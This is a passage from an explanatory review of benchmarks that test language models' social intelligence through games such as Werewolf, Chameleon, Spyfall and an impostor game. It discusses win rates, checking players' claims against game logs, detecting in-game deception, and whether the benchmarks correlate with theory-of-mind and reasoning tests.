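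Undercover shows a more impressive kind of inference. Each of six players gets a word and describes it, but two have a slightly different word from the rest, and nobody knows which group they are in. In one game, GPT-4o's players had "telescope" and GPT-5-mini's had "microscope". After one of GPT-4o's players mentioned an observatory, a GPT-5-mini player claimed it would use its object "to study distant objects in the sky". It had worked out that it was in the minority and what the other word was like, and its side won. Minority players who blended in like this, all of them GPT-5-mini's, were eliminated in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word.

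### What the discussion contributes

If these games test social skill, players should do worse when they can't talk. The researchers replayed Werewolves with the same models, roles and seats but no discussion. The Werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. GPT-5-mini's village team won 96% of its games with discussion and 30% without it.

The village lost mainly because the Seer couldn't share what it had learned. The Seer still voted for a Werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting.

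Removing the discussion also removes a chance to reason in writing before voting. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the discussion with a private turn for each player to think. This hardly helped GPT-5-mini's village team, which won 22% of its games, so the benefit of discussion had come from what the players told one another.

Discussion also accounts for most of the differences between models. Without it, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings in Werewolves shrank from 725 points to 232. In Resistance, where players can also learn from team proposals, votes and mission results, the Spies' win rate rose less without discussion, from 59% to 70%.

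### Giving away a secret by explaining a suspicion

Talking can also hurt a player's chances. In Chameleon, five players see a card with 16 words on one topic. Four of them, the Citizens, know the secret word, and the fifth, the Chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they discuss the clues and vote on who the Chameleon is. A Chameleon who gets caught can still win by guessing the word, so the Citizens' clues have to show one another that they know the word without revealing it.

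Weak models fail immediately by giving the secret word itself as their clue. Five of the ten models sometimes did this, and Qwen3-1.7B did it in every game. In one game, all four of its Citizens gave the clue "sleet" when that was the secret word.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never made this mistake, but they named the word during the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini's Citizens gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout". These are good clues, at least for players who don't know much about rugby, but one Citizen then explained that they "all point to rugby".

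To argue that someone's clue is suspicious, a player compares it with clues that fit, and the most natural way to show that they fit is to name the secret word. The player is concentrating on persuading the other Citizens and forgets that the Chameleon can hear the explanation too. A more careful Citizen could have made the same accusation without naming the word, by saying that four of the clues clearly belonged together and that the fifth would suit half the card.

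The leaks helped the Chameleon guess the secret word. In games where nobody had given the word as a clue, a caught Chameleon guessed it 63% of the time if a Citizen had named it in the discussion and 15% of the time otherwise.

The prompt may partly explain why the models give away the secret. The rules list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion, and its messages appear in the transcript, but nothing explicitly states that the Chameleon reads the Citizens' messages. A person playing at a table would see the Chameleon sitting there. Adding a one-sentence warning would show whether the models can't keep the secret or just don't realise they need to.

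### A word game that rewards knowing your partner

*Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents* (Parikh and Ghosal, 2026) studies a related cooperative problem. In its game, Connections, one player, the Setter, thinks of a word and reveals its first letter. The other players, the guessers, try to make the Setter reveal more. One guesser thinks of any word that starts with the letters revealed so far and gives a clue to it. If another guesser gets the word and the Setter doesn't, the Setter reveals the next letter. If the Setter gets it, the clue fails.

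A clue that everyone understands is therefore useless, and so is one that nobody does. Suppose there are n guessers, and everyone who hears a clue has the same chance, p, of getting it. The clue succeeds if the Setter misses it and at least one of the other n − 1 guessers gets it:

P(success) = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1))

With two guessers, the chance that the clue works is (1 − p) × p, which is highest when p is 0.5, at 25%. With five guessers, the best clue is harder, with p at about 0.33, because only one of the four partners has to get it. That clue works about 53% of the time.

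Good players can do better by using what they know about each other. If the letter is B, "the sport I played at school" is an excellent clue to "badminton" when the partner is an old classmate and the Setter isn't. The formula leaves this out because it assumes the Setter and the partner are equally likely to understand a clue.

Parikh and Ghosal had GPT-4o play all three roles for 19 words. Of the 1,575 clues in their published results, the Setter blocked 46%, the partner missed 47%, and only 7% earned a new letter. Well-chosen clues could succeed 25% of the time if the players guessed independently. But the players were all the same model and tended to think of the same word, so a clue that was easy enough for the partner was usually easy enough for the Setter too.

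Strict matching also caused some of the failures. In one round, the clue-giver's word was "xylograph", and the partner's answer, "xylography", counted as wrong.

When the researchers gave the players different professions, ages or cultural backgrounds and shared these details with the other players, the players used them in their clues. They didn't try to discover such details themselves, as people do over several rounds. The study doesn't compare models or give figures for this last finding, so it is more a demonstration of an interesting game than a measurement of ability.

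### What goes into a win rate

A model's win rate depends partly on which roles it gets. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model play every seat in Werewolf, the village won 73.4% of games under the standard rules. The Seer could reveal its identity at once, and the Doctor could then protect it every night. The researchers stopped the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, let tied votes pass without an elimination and made some smaller changes, which lowered the village's win rate to 56.7%.

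Suppose two equally good models each play 100 games under the standard rules, one on the village side 90 times and the other 50 times. If the village wins 73% of games, we would expect the first model to win about 68 games and the second 50. *SocialGym* avoids this bias by giving each model both sides equally often and rating the sides separately.

A model's results also depend on its teammates, since a Villager who plays well can still lose if the others ignore it. In *SocialGym*, one model fills every seat on a team, so it can't lose because of a different model on its side. This makes the results easier to interpret but doesn't show how well a model works with other models. Copies of the same model may also agree too readily, as Qwen3-1.7B's players did in Insider, though this sometimes happens to help them.

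The opponents can matter even more. As Werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of games against the other models but only 37% against itself. Balanced opponents make comparisons within the tournament fair, and each model's rating changed by only eight points on average when the researchers fitted it separately against strong, middling and weak opponents. But all the opponents came from the same ten models, none of which was very strong, and no people took part.

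Finally, scores depend on the prompt as well as the model. *SocialGym* gives every model the same template, which may suit some better than others. Models also have to reply in a fixed format, and the engine couldn't use 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's replies as written, compared with 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's. Some of the smallest model's losses were therefore due to formatting errors. A balanced schedule can't correct for any of this, and measuring how much the prompt matters requires running the games with different prompts.

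### Strategy playbooks

In one experiment, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B played Werewolves, Spyfall and Resistance. Each model played ten games against itself, read the transcripts and wrote a playbook of advice. It then played against itself again, with the playbook in only one side's prompt.

A playbook based on the same game raised GPT-5-mini's rating by 51 points on average, with a 95% interval from 16 to 90. Between evenly matched sides, that gain would raise the win rate from 50% to about 57%. Nearly all the improvement came from the game Werewolves, where the werewolf side's win rate rose from 37% to 67%. The playbook made little difference in Spyfall and Resistance. Qwen3-32B gained 22 points, which could be due to chance.

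The advice didn't carry over to other games. Playbooks based on all three games, or only on the other two, lowered both models' average ratings slightly. None of the three later versions of GPT-5-mini's playbook, rewritten after further games, did as well as the first.

In another condition, the models wrote a playbook from the rules alone, then criticised and revised it twice without playing. Bad advice in GPT-5-mini's playbooks lowered its rating by 157 points. Its Werewolf playbook recommended "probe votes", in which a player votes against someone to see who defends them. Both Werewolves announced such votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the villagers mostly responded by voting to eliminate them. Its Resistance playbook advised Spies to sabotage any mission that both of them were on. This exposed them both, and they won one game out of 60.

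The same model can win 67%, 37% or 18% of its games as a Werewolf, depending on a page or two of advice. These differences are as large as many differences between models. A low score may therefore mean that a model could have carried out a good strategy but didn't think of one.

### Ratings of stronger models

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested stronger models, including several frontier models as of February 2026, in 31,472 games of the eight-player Werewolf described above. To separate skill from the luck of role assignment, they compared models only within the same role. If one model wins 60% of its games as Seer and another wins 52%, the first is credited with an eight-point advantage, regardless of how often Seers win overall. They then give more weight to the roles and pairings that best distinguish between models.

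| Model | Role-adjusted rating | Elo rating (lowest model set to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 |

GPT-5 mini came first in *SocialGym* but last here. The two results are compatible because the other players here were much stronger. The role-adjusted ratings are nearly all negative because each model faces strong opponents more often than weak ones. Both methods rank the models in the same order, and with so many games, most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. Stronger models have come out since.

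Teams in these games combined different models, so the researchers could also estimate how good a partner each model was. They calculated how a team's win rate changed when one model replaced another in the same role. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised the win rate on average, in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning were weak as Seers, perhaps because they had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion.

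*MINDGAMES* (2026) shows that a ranking can be badly wrong even when the rules decide every result. In the competition it reports, 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games, including Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Werewolf. The ranking compares these agents, each with its own training, prompts and programs, rather than the models behind them. In the other three games, a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model finished ahead of agents based on GPT-5.

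In the final stage of Secret Mafia, half of the games contained at least one invalid move, such as trying to protect a dead player. The winner among the smaller agents made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129. In 61 of those games, an opponent's error counted as a forfeit. Games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than 3 turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12. An agent could therefore rank highly by making valid moves while others dropped out, without much deception or detection of it.

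The report suggests treating a ranking as mainly a measure of which models can follow the rules if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that end early typically last less than half the normal length.

The balance between the sides also differed from *Game Arena*'s. The Mafia side had a clear advantage. One team's agent won 88 to 96% of its games as Mafia but at first only 16% as a villager, which rose to 60% after the team improved it. Several teams also found that their models were reluctant to tell outright lies as Mafia. A win rate can't show whether such a model is bad at deceiving people or unwilling to do it.

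## Checking what players say and decide during a game

A win rate is an outcome score because it depends only on how games end. A process score measures what players say and decide during a game. *SocialGym*'s counts of correct votes and leaked secrets are simple process scores, and other researchers have examined the play more closely.

### Why good play can lose

Suppose a villager in Werewolf works out that Omar has a 60% chance of being a Werewolf, and that no one else has more than a 20% chance. She should vote to eliminate Omar, but there is a 40% chance that he is innocent. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* that a player can also lose after a good decision because a teammate made a mistake, or win after a poor one because an opponent did.

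Playing more games reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. If one strategy wins 60% of the time and another wins 50%, researchers need nearly 400 games with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even a clear change in the win rate can be hard to explain. In Gao and colleagues' nine-player games, a program estimated how likely each player was to be a Werewolf. When the players could see these estimates, the village's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0%. Gao and colleagues say they don't know why. Better reasoning by the villagers may not be the cause, because players' choices matched the program's suggestions only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates to the Werewolves alone helped the village more than giving them to the village alone.

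Gao and colleagues propose sorting decisions that depart from the program's suggestion into three kinds. Some are harmful, because the player ignored good evidence. Others are justified, because the player noticed something in the conversation that the program missed. The rest are strategic, as when a Werewolf votes against a partner to look innocent. They haven't tested this method on a large scale, and somebody still has to decide what good play would have been.

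### Comparing models with strong human players

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the choices of strong human players as their standard. They transcribed more than 80 games with 48 players from Panda Kill, a television programme in which people play Werewolf. They also reconstructed the votes and night events, and marked decisive moments involving each game's most valuable player.

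For each of these moments, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules, the public events and the speeches so far, and wrote a question from that player's point of view. Annotators turned what the player did next into the correct answer. Gemini then wrote some of the wrong answers by changing the situation slightly, for example by hiding a clue, and working out the best move in the changed situation. It wrote the others by keeping the real situation but reasoning with a typical bias, such as trusting someone for being friendly. People checked the results. Each question has nine options, so guessing gets about 11% right.

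In one game, a Werewolf could reveal himself during the day to end the discussion and start the night. Player 7, secretly a Werewolf, argued that he must be innocent, because if he and Player 4 were Werewolves, Player 4 would reveal himself and they would win. This sounded like a defence to the villagers, but Player 7 was also telling his partner to reveal himself. The correct answer describes this hidden instruction.

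Two other tasks test the model's decisions. In one, the model votes, and its vote counts as correct if it matches the vote of the most valuable player on the winning side. In the other, the model names the players on the opposing side.

| Model | Speech questions | Same vote as the human | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
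| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 31.7% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

These models all date from 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Eight of the 15 models that Song and colleagues tested scored below 50% on the speech questions. Models were generally better at choosing persuasive statements than at inferring roles or weighing alternatives.

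Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten-point lead on the speech questions is suspicious, because the model also wrote them. It didn't come first on either of the other tasks, which don't depend on its wording. The vote scores are weak evidence, though. All the published scores are multiples of 1/165, which suggests there were only 33 votes, each answered five times. That would give a margin of error of about 15 points.

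### When several moves are sound

Agreement with a strong player is a sensible standard when one move is clearly best, but Werewolf often offers several good moves. Player 7 might also have won by turning the other players against someone else. Nobody replayed the game to test this, so the answer key contains only a choice that worked in one game.

Taking the answer key from winners' choices also makes the process score depend on the outcome again. A risky bluff can be counted as the correct answer because it happened to work, while an excellent vote by a player on the losing side never enters the key.

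Song and colleagues don't report how often other strong players would choose the keyed answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72% is as good as an expert's score if those players would choose it 70% of the time, but far behind if they would choose it 95% of the time. Researchers could find out by asking ten strong players the same questions, and could then give partial credit for any move that several of them chose.

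Comparing votes with those of skilled human players has one advantage over checking them against the true roles. It can give a Werewolf credit for voting against a partner to gain the villagers' trust, which may be good play.

People can also judge the players' reasoning without fixing a correct move in advance. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), raters read whole games, including the players' private beliefs. They judge whether the evidence available at the time supported those beliefs, and whether the players' statements and votes were consistent with the beliefs. The raters don't know which version of the model played. Their instructions warn them not to give a high score just because the good side won, though knowing the result may still influence them.

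### Checking claims against the game log

Researchers can check some statements against the game's own records, without an expert judge. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which five crew members and one impostor move between ten rooms. The crew do tasks, and the impostor kills crew members. When somebody finds a body, the survivors meet to discuss and vote on whom to eject. The game engine logs where everyone is at each time step, or "tick".

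The checking works as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 splits each statement into separate claims. A claim can say where someone was, whom the speaker saw or what someone was doing, or it can accuse or defend a player.
2. A program converts expressions such as "this round" into a range of ticks.
3. The program compares the claim with the log. It marks the claim as true, false, right except for the room, a near miss or unverifiable. A near miss is a claim about a whole period that was true for only part of it.
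4. For accusations, the program records whether the target was the impostor. It also records whether the accuser had observed something relevant, was following another player's accusation in the same meeting, or had neither kind of support.

Only the first step uses a language model, so the same list of claims always gets the same verdicts.

Across 270 games, 15.1% of the crew's checkable claims about where people were or whom they had seen were false, and 11.5% of accusations had neither kind of support. The paper's abstract attributes the 15.1% to "the strongest agent", but its tables show that it is the average over all the games. GPT-5.5, which won most often as the crew, did slightly worse than this average on both measures:

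| Model playing the crew | Games won | False location or sighting claims | Unsupported accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 12.2% |

In one game, a GPT-5.5 crew member insisted that it had seen Diana alive in a room after she had died. Crew members have no reason to lie about this, so such claims are presumably mistakes. A team can make many such mistakes and still win, so the win rate doesn't reveal them.

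### How much the log can settle

A person checked 200 of the extracted claims and found that 199 had been extracted and judged correctly. In another sample, GPT-5.5 had found 220 of the 223 claims that a person listed. But the results changed when Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 extract the claims from 30 of the games instead. It found 71.6 claims per game, compared with GPT-5.5's 60.4, and the share of false location and sighting claims rose from 12.4% to 21.4%, although the players' statements were the same. The share of unsupported accusations hardly changed (10.9% and 9.5%). The rate of false claims therefore depends heavily on how a model divides up and interprets the statements, so the 15.1% is only a rough estimate.

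The definition of support is also debatable. Suppose one player accuses Bob for no reason and three others repeat the accusation. Only the first accusation counts as unsupported, because the others follow an earlier one. An accusation would also count as unsupported if it came from a player who saw nobody but worked out from everyone's routes that only Bob could have reached the body, even though that player may have reasoned better than anyone else at the meeting.

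Yuan and colleagues judged the impostors' lies crude because only 1.3% of their deceptive claims were near misses. But only claims about a whole period can be near misses, so a clever lie about a single moment counts as crude too. A misleading statement that is literally true doesn't count as deception.

Players also can't safely treat a false statement as a sign of guilt. About 23% of the crew's checkable claims were not fully true, compared with 37% of the impostor's. Suppose four crew members and the impostor are at a meeting and make equally many checkable claims. Before anyone speaks, each has a 20% chance of being the impostor. Finding that one of a player's claims is untrue raises that chance to only about 29%:

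0.37 / (0.37 + 4 × 0.23) = 0.29

The crew ejected the impostor after 75.2% of meetings in which the impostor told a checkable lie. It isn't clear whether the crew had noticed the lie, because Yuan and colleagues don't give the ejection rate for meetings without one.

### Judging whether people are telling the truth

To tell a lie from a mistake, researchers need to know what the speaker knew. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in MIDA, a benchmark of 2,360 statements from recorded human games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf. In this game, some players can secretly swap roles during the night, so a player may sincerely claim a role they no longer have.

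People first recorded what each player did during the night. Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled each statement true if it followed from what the speaker knew, false if it contradicted that knowledge, and neutral otherwise, which covers questions, guesses and opinions. The models being tested see the conversation so far and can also receive images and sound, but they aren't told the players' roles or night actions.

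Most table talk is neutral, which makes the scores easy to misread. These are the results for the part of the benchmark with less experienced players:

| Solver | All statements | True and false statements only |
|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 84.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.3% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.2% | 68.5% |
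| Random guessing | 33.5% | 33.1% |

None of the 12 models matched the overall accuracy of a solver that labels every statement neutral. Leaving out the neutral statements, as the last column does, gives Llama-3-8B a very high score even though it didn't correctly identify a single false statement. All its correct answers in that column were therefore "true", and a solver that always answered "true" would have scored at least as high.

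Without the earlier dialogue, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on true and false statements fell from 39.4% to 13.4%, but its overall accuracy rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, presumably because it answered "neutral" more often. Adding one video frame helped slightly, but adding information about faces, bodies and voices together made its performance much worse. These models are old now, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones use such cues.

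The labels are probably fairly good. When people checked a fifth of the statements by less experienced players, they agreed with 96.6% of the labels. But most of these labels were an easy "neutral", and the checkers were correcting existing labels rather than labelling from scratch. In the other part of the benchmark, which has experienced players, about 52% of players' claims about their own identity were false, compared with 19% for the less experienced players. Nobody reports a similar check of the labels for the experienced players.

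When models play, researchers can also ask them whether they are lying. In *WOLF* (2025), speakers rate their own honesty and the other players rate how deceptive each statement seems. Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right more than 70% of the time, but their overall accuracy was only 52%. This method gives better evidence of intent than a game log does, provided that the models report their intentions correctly.

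### What a low detection rate means

Another approach tests whether a reader can pick out the deceivers, instead of checking individual statements. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia (another name for Werewolf) played by GPT-4o with 28 played by people. The detector, GPT-4-Turbo, read the daytime conversation without the players' roles and named two players as the mafia.

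| | GPT-4o's games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia member identified | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| The same by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Both identified | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| The same by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that GPT-4o deceives better than people do. The averages count each game several times, because the detector made a new prediction for each day of play. With so few games, the six-point gap could easily be chance. It also shrinks to about four points after subtracting what random guessing would achieve. Among the few games that lasted four days, the detector did better on GPT-4o's games than on people's (78% against 62.5%).

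Even a large and reliable gap wouldn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o was a skilled liar. The detector might have had trouble because innocent players also behaved suspiciously or accused the wrong people. In one case, the detector suspected an innocent player, Ronny, partly because the other players kept voting for him.

The transcripts also differed in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged 6. GPT-4o also sent more messages, so its games averaged about 29,500 words, compared with 430 for the human games. Kao and colleagues argue that length wasn't a problem, since the detector improved as it read more days of play. But later days also add votes and deaths, which could help the detector more than the extra text hurts it. A fairer test would put GPT-4o and people in the same games with a limit on message length, then compare how often a detector correctly identifies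 each as mafia.

A high detection rate is equally ambiguous. In *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five model judges read single statements from Chinese Werewolf games between models and guessed whether the speaker was an ordinary Werewolf or an ordinary villager. They were right 60.8 to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. However, nobody checked whether the statements were true. Werewolves have different goals and know who their partners are, so they may sound different even when they are honest.

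Such differences can be large. In another test by Cui and colleagues, a simple text classifier separated the Werewolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, and separated players with special roles on the villagers' side, such as the Seer, from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy. The classifier had therefore learned to recognise roles rather than lies.

### Changing the language and the culture

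All these measures also depend on what the players talk about. *Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) varied the topic in 9,000 games between six models. In each game, four players know a secret place or food, and the fifth, the spy, sees only a list of 30 possibilities. The players question one another. The spy tries to guess the secret, while the others try to identify the spy without giving the secret away.

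Wibowo and colleagues first translated a list of generic places from English into three other languages, so that only the language changed. They then replaced the places with landmarks or foods from Indonesia, China or Egypt. The table gives the percentage of the spies' guesses that were correct:

| Language | Generic places | Local places | Local foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.3% | not tested | not tested |
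| Indonesian | 67.1% | 49.6% | 40.9% |
| Chinese | 64.2% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 59.5% | 33.8% | 24.4% |

Changing the language lowered accuracy by at most eight points, while switching to local content lowered it by 10 to 35. The models probably know less about local places and foods, but the new lists may also contain more similar options. For example, when the answer was naan, spies guessed another Chinese flatbread as often as naan.

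A spy can guess wrong because other players gave misleading answers. In some games the secret was loloh cemcem, a traditional Indonesian drink. Some weaker models on the other side didn't know what it was and answered as if it were fried food. The spy then reasonably guessed martabak, a kind of stuffed pancake, but the game counts this as a loss for the spy.

Most of these problems don't show up in the win-loss ratings, which only compare the models with one another. The ratings barely change if every model gets worse at Egyptian food by a similar amount. Researchers have to look at the guesses to notice the drop.

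As a non-spy, Llama-3.1-8B gave away the secret in 17.3% of its English games and 37.1% of its Indonesian ones, while the two Gemini models never did. The Indonesian games included local content and the English ones didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. About a fifth of all games ended because a player quit, for instance through a formatting error, and only 12% ended with a vote. The results therefore depend much more on guessing and following the format than on catching the spy.

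### One statement judged by four standards

Suppose the impostor in *QUACK* did some work in the medbay, then killed Eve in another room. At the meeting, the impostor says truthfully that they were in the medbay and doesn't mention the other room.

| Standard | How it would judge the statement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A strong player's choice | Good if the strong player did the same | Other moves that were just as good |
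| The game log | True | Misleading omissions, and the difference between a lie and a mistake |
| A detector | Successful if the detector suspects someone else | Whether the impostor was convincing or the others looked guilty |
| Truth given what the speaker knew | True | Misleading omissions |

The game log is the most useful standard for checking whether an agent reports events accurately, a skill that matters well beyond games. It is a poor measure of skill at deception, because an impostor's best statement may be indistinguishable from an honest one. To measure deception, researchers need to know what the other players came to believe and whether humans would have believed it too. *QUACK*'s engine lets a person take any seat, but Yuan and colleagues have left games with human players for future work.

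## Whether the different tests measure the same ability

Social intelligence benchmarks include quizzes, murder mysteries, role-played sales and games of Werewolf. If they all measure one ability, models that do well on one should also do well on the others. Scores on the social tests should correlate more closely with one another than with scores on general reasoning tests. Otherwise, the social tests would only be measuring general ability. The scores should also predict how models behave outside the tests, especially with people.

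The George Washington test did not meet this standard in humans, and few researchers have checked whether tests of language models meet it. *SocialGym* has the most useful data, because its ten models also have scores on six benchmarks that aren't games.

### Ten models on games and question sets

Two of the six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, test general knowledge and reasoning. ToMBench and FANToM test theory of mind with multiple-choice questions about what the characters in a story or conversation know and believe. A question might ask whether a character knows about a theft that the others discussed while he was out of the room. ConfAIde and PrivacyLens test whether a model recognises when sharing private information would be inappropriate.

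The researchers compared the models' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated:

| Game rating | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM | ConfAIde | PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 competitive games | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
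| Normal-form games | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Economic games | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.61 |

The top two rows look encouraging. The game ratings correlate most strongly with the theory-of-mind tests, and a little less with general knowledge.

In the scores that *SocialGym* publishes for each model, ToMBench and FANToM correlate at only 0.73, although they are supposed to measure the same thing. ToMBench correlates more strongly with MMLU-Pro (0.83), much as the parts of the George Washington test correlated more strongly with verbal tests than with one another. FANToM is more distinct from MMLU-Pro, with a correlation of 0.58. The two general benchmarks rank the models almost identically (0.99).

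A correlation of 0.73 isn't especially high for two benchmarks, whatever they measure. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which the average correlation between tests was also 0.73.

### How little ten models can settle

With only ten models, all these correlations are uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n models comes from converting it to a different scale:

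z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of ±1.96 / √(n − 3)

For the correlation of 0.89 between the games and ToMBench, z is 1.42 and the margin is 0.74. Converting the ends of that range back gives an interval of 0.59 to 0.97. The same calculation for MMLU-Pro's 0.79 gives 0.32 to 0.95. (The formula is slightly too optimistic for rank correlations, so the real intervals are a little wider.)

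These intervals overlap almost completely, but comparing them isn't a proper test of the difference because both correlations come from the same ten models. A test that accounts for this gives a p-value of about 0.3 for the difference. The results are good evidence that the game ratings correlate with ToMBench scores (convergent validity), but very weak evidence that they correlate more strongly with ToMBench than with MMLU-Pro (discriminant validity). If the true correlations were 0.89 and 0.79, researchers would need about 60 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

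The games and ToMBench may measure something in common beyond general knowledge. Holding MMLU-Pro ranks constant lowers the correlation between them from 0.89 to about 0.68, but the interval for the lower figure runs from just above 0 to 0.93.

### Bigger models do better at nearly everything

Differences in model size alone could produce many of these correlations. Seven of the ten models have published sizes, ranging from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Among those seven, size correlates at about 0.96 with the overall game rating and 0.85 with ToMBench. If the game ratings and ToMBench scores were related only because larger models do better on both, we would expect them to correlate at about 0.82 (0.96 × 0.85). Their actual correlation among these models is 0.86.

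So there is very little left for a shared social ability to explain, at least in this small group. Such an ability could still exist, because the numbers would look the same if bigger models understood people better and this helped them in both tests.

Models of similar size can also differ widely on one test and very little on another. Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B have almost the same game rating (955 and 953), but Qwen3-4B scores 67.2 on MMLU-Pro and Gemma3-4B scores 41.7. Whatever Qwen3-4B learned that raised its MMLU-Pro score apparently didn't help it win games.

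### Keeping secrets

The best evidence for a distinctly social ability in *SocialGym* comes from how well models keep secrets rather than whether they win. *SocialGym* measures how often models playing Citizens in Chameleon avoid giving the secret word as their clue, and how often models playing Non-Spies in Spyfall avoid naming the location. It also uses a model as a judge to rate secret-keeping in all six hidden-role games.

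| Measure of secret-keeping | FANToM | PrivacyLens | MMLU-Pro and GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon clues | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| Spyfall discussion | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| Model judge, six games | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 and 0.09 |

This makes sense, because a player who loses track of who knows what will give secrets away. The gaps are also much larger than the one between 0.89 and 0.79, and they appear in all three measures. But the intervals are wide, at 0.66 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.91 and −0.18 to 0.86 for a correlation of 0.51.

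The correlation could also partly reflect a difference between developers. The ten models come from three companies, so they aren't independent cases. Four belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and they took the bottom four places on FANToM. All four also often named the location in Spyfall. Something about how Alibaba trained them could have hurt both scores.

The Chameleon measure also leaves out the discussion after the clues. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o get perfect scores on it, even though they later named the secret word in most of their games. Counting those leaks would change the ranking and could change the correlations.

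ConfAIde's correlations with the three measures of secret-keeping depended heavily on its scoring rule. Under the original rule, they were −0.32, 0.09 and −0.56, as if models that kept secrets in games were worse at protecting privacy. In the part of ConfAIde that the researchers used, the model proposes a reply for a character who knows somebody's secret. The original rule counts a leak whenever the model's answer names the person the secret is about. Gemma3-27B named that person outside the proposed reply in 81% of its answers, for instance while explaining why the reply would protect them. When the researchers scored only the reply, the correlations became 0.37, 0.73 and 0.19.

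The weak links between winning games and scores on the privacy tests are poor evidence that the two measure separate abilities. ConfAIde's original scoring was misleading, and all ten models scored between 89% and 99% on PrivacyLens, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### Evidence that the abilities differ

Wang and colleagues claimed that social intelligence is largely separate from problem-solving, based on two pairs of models in SocialArena. Pairs like these, which match on one kind of test and differ on another, are easy to find even when two abilities are closely related. Two tests that correlate at 0.8 will still rank about a fifth of all model pairs in opposite orders. With SocialArena's 15 models, that would be about 21 of the 105 pairs.

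The rest of the ranking also fits the claim badly. The three models at the bottom of SocialArena are all fairly small. If social intelligence had nothing to do with general ability, we would expect some small models near the top.

Llama 2 is a similar example from an older generation of models. It matched GPT-3.5 on static tests but did poorly in SOTOPIA, though Zhou and colleagues note that some of the static results may come from other versions of GPT-3.5. SOTOPIA is also interactive as well as social, unlike those tests, so Llama 2 may just have been bad at long conversations of any kind. Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several abilities with several methods for this reason. A fair comparison would include interactive tasks with no social content, such as the number-guessing game in AR-Bench.

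There is stronger evidence that results differ between one social test and another. SocialArena's rankings, for example, often changed from one kind of scene to another. But the rankings for scenes about work, business and neighbours resembled the one for conflict. Wang and colleagues say this is because many of those scenes also involve a conflict.

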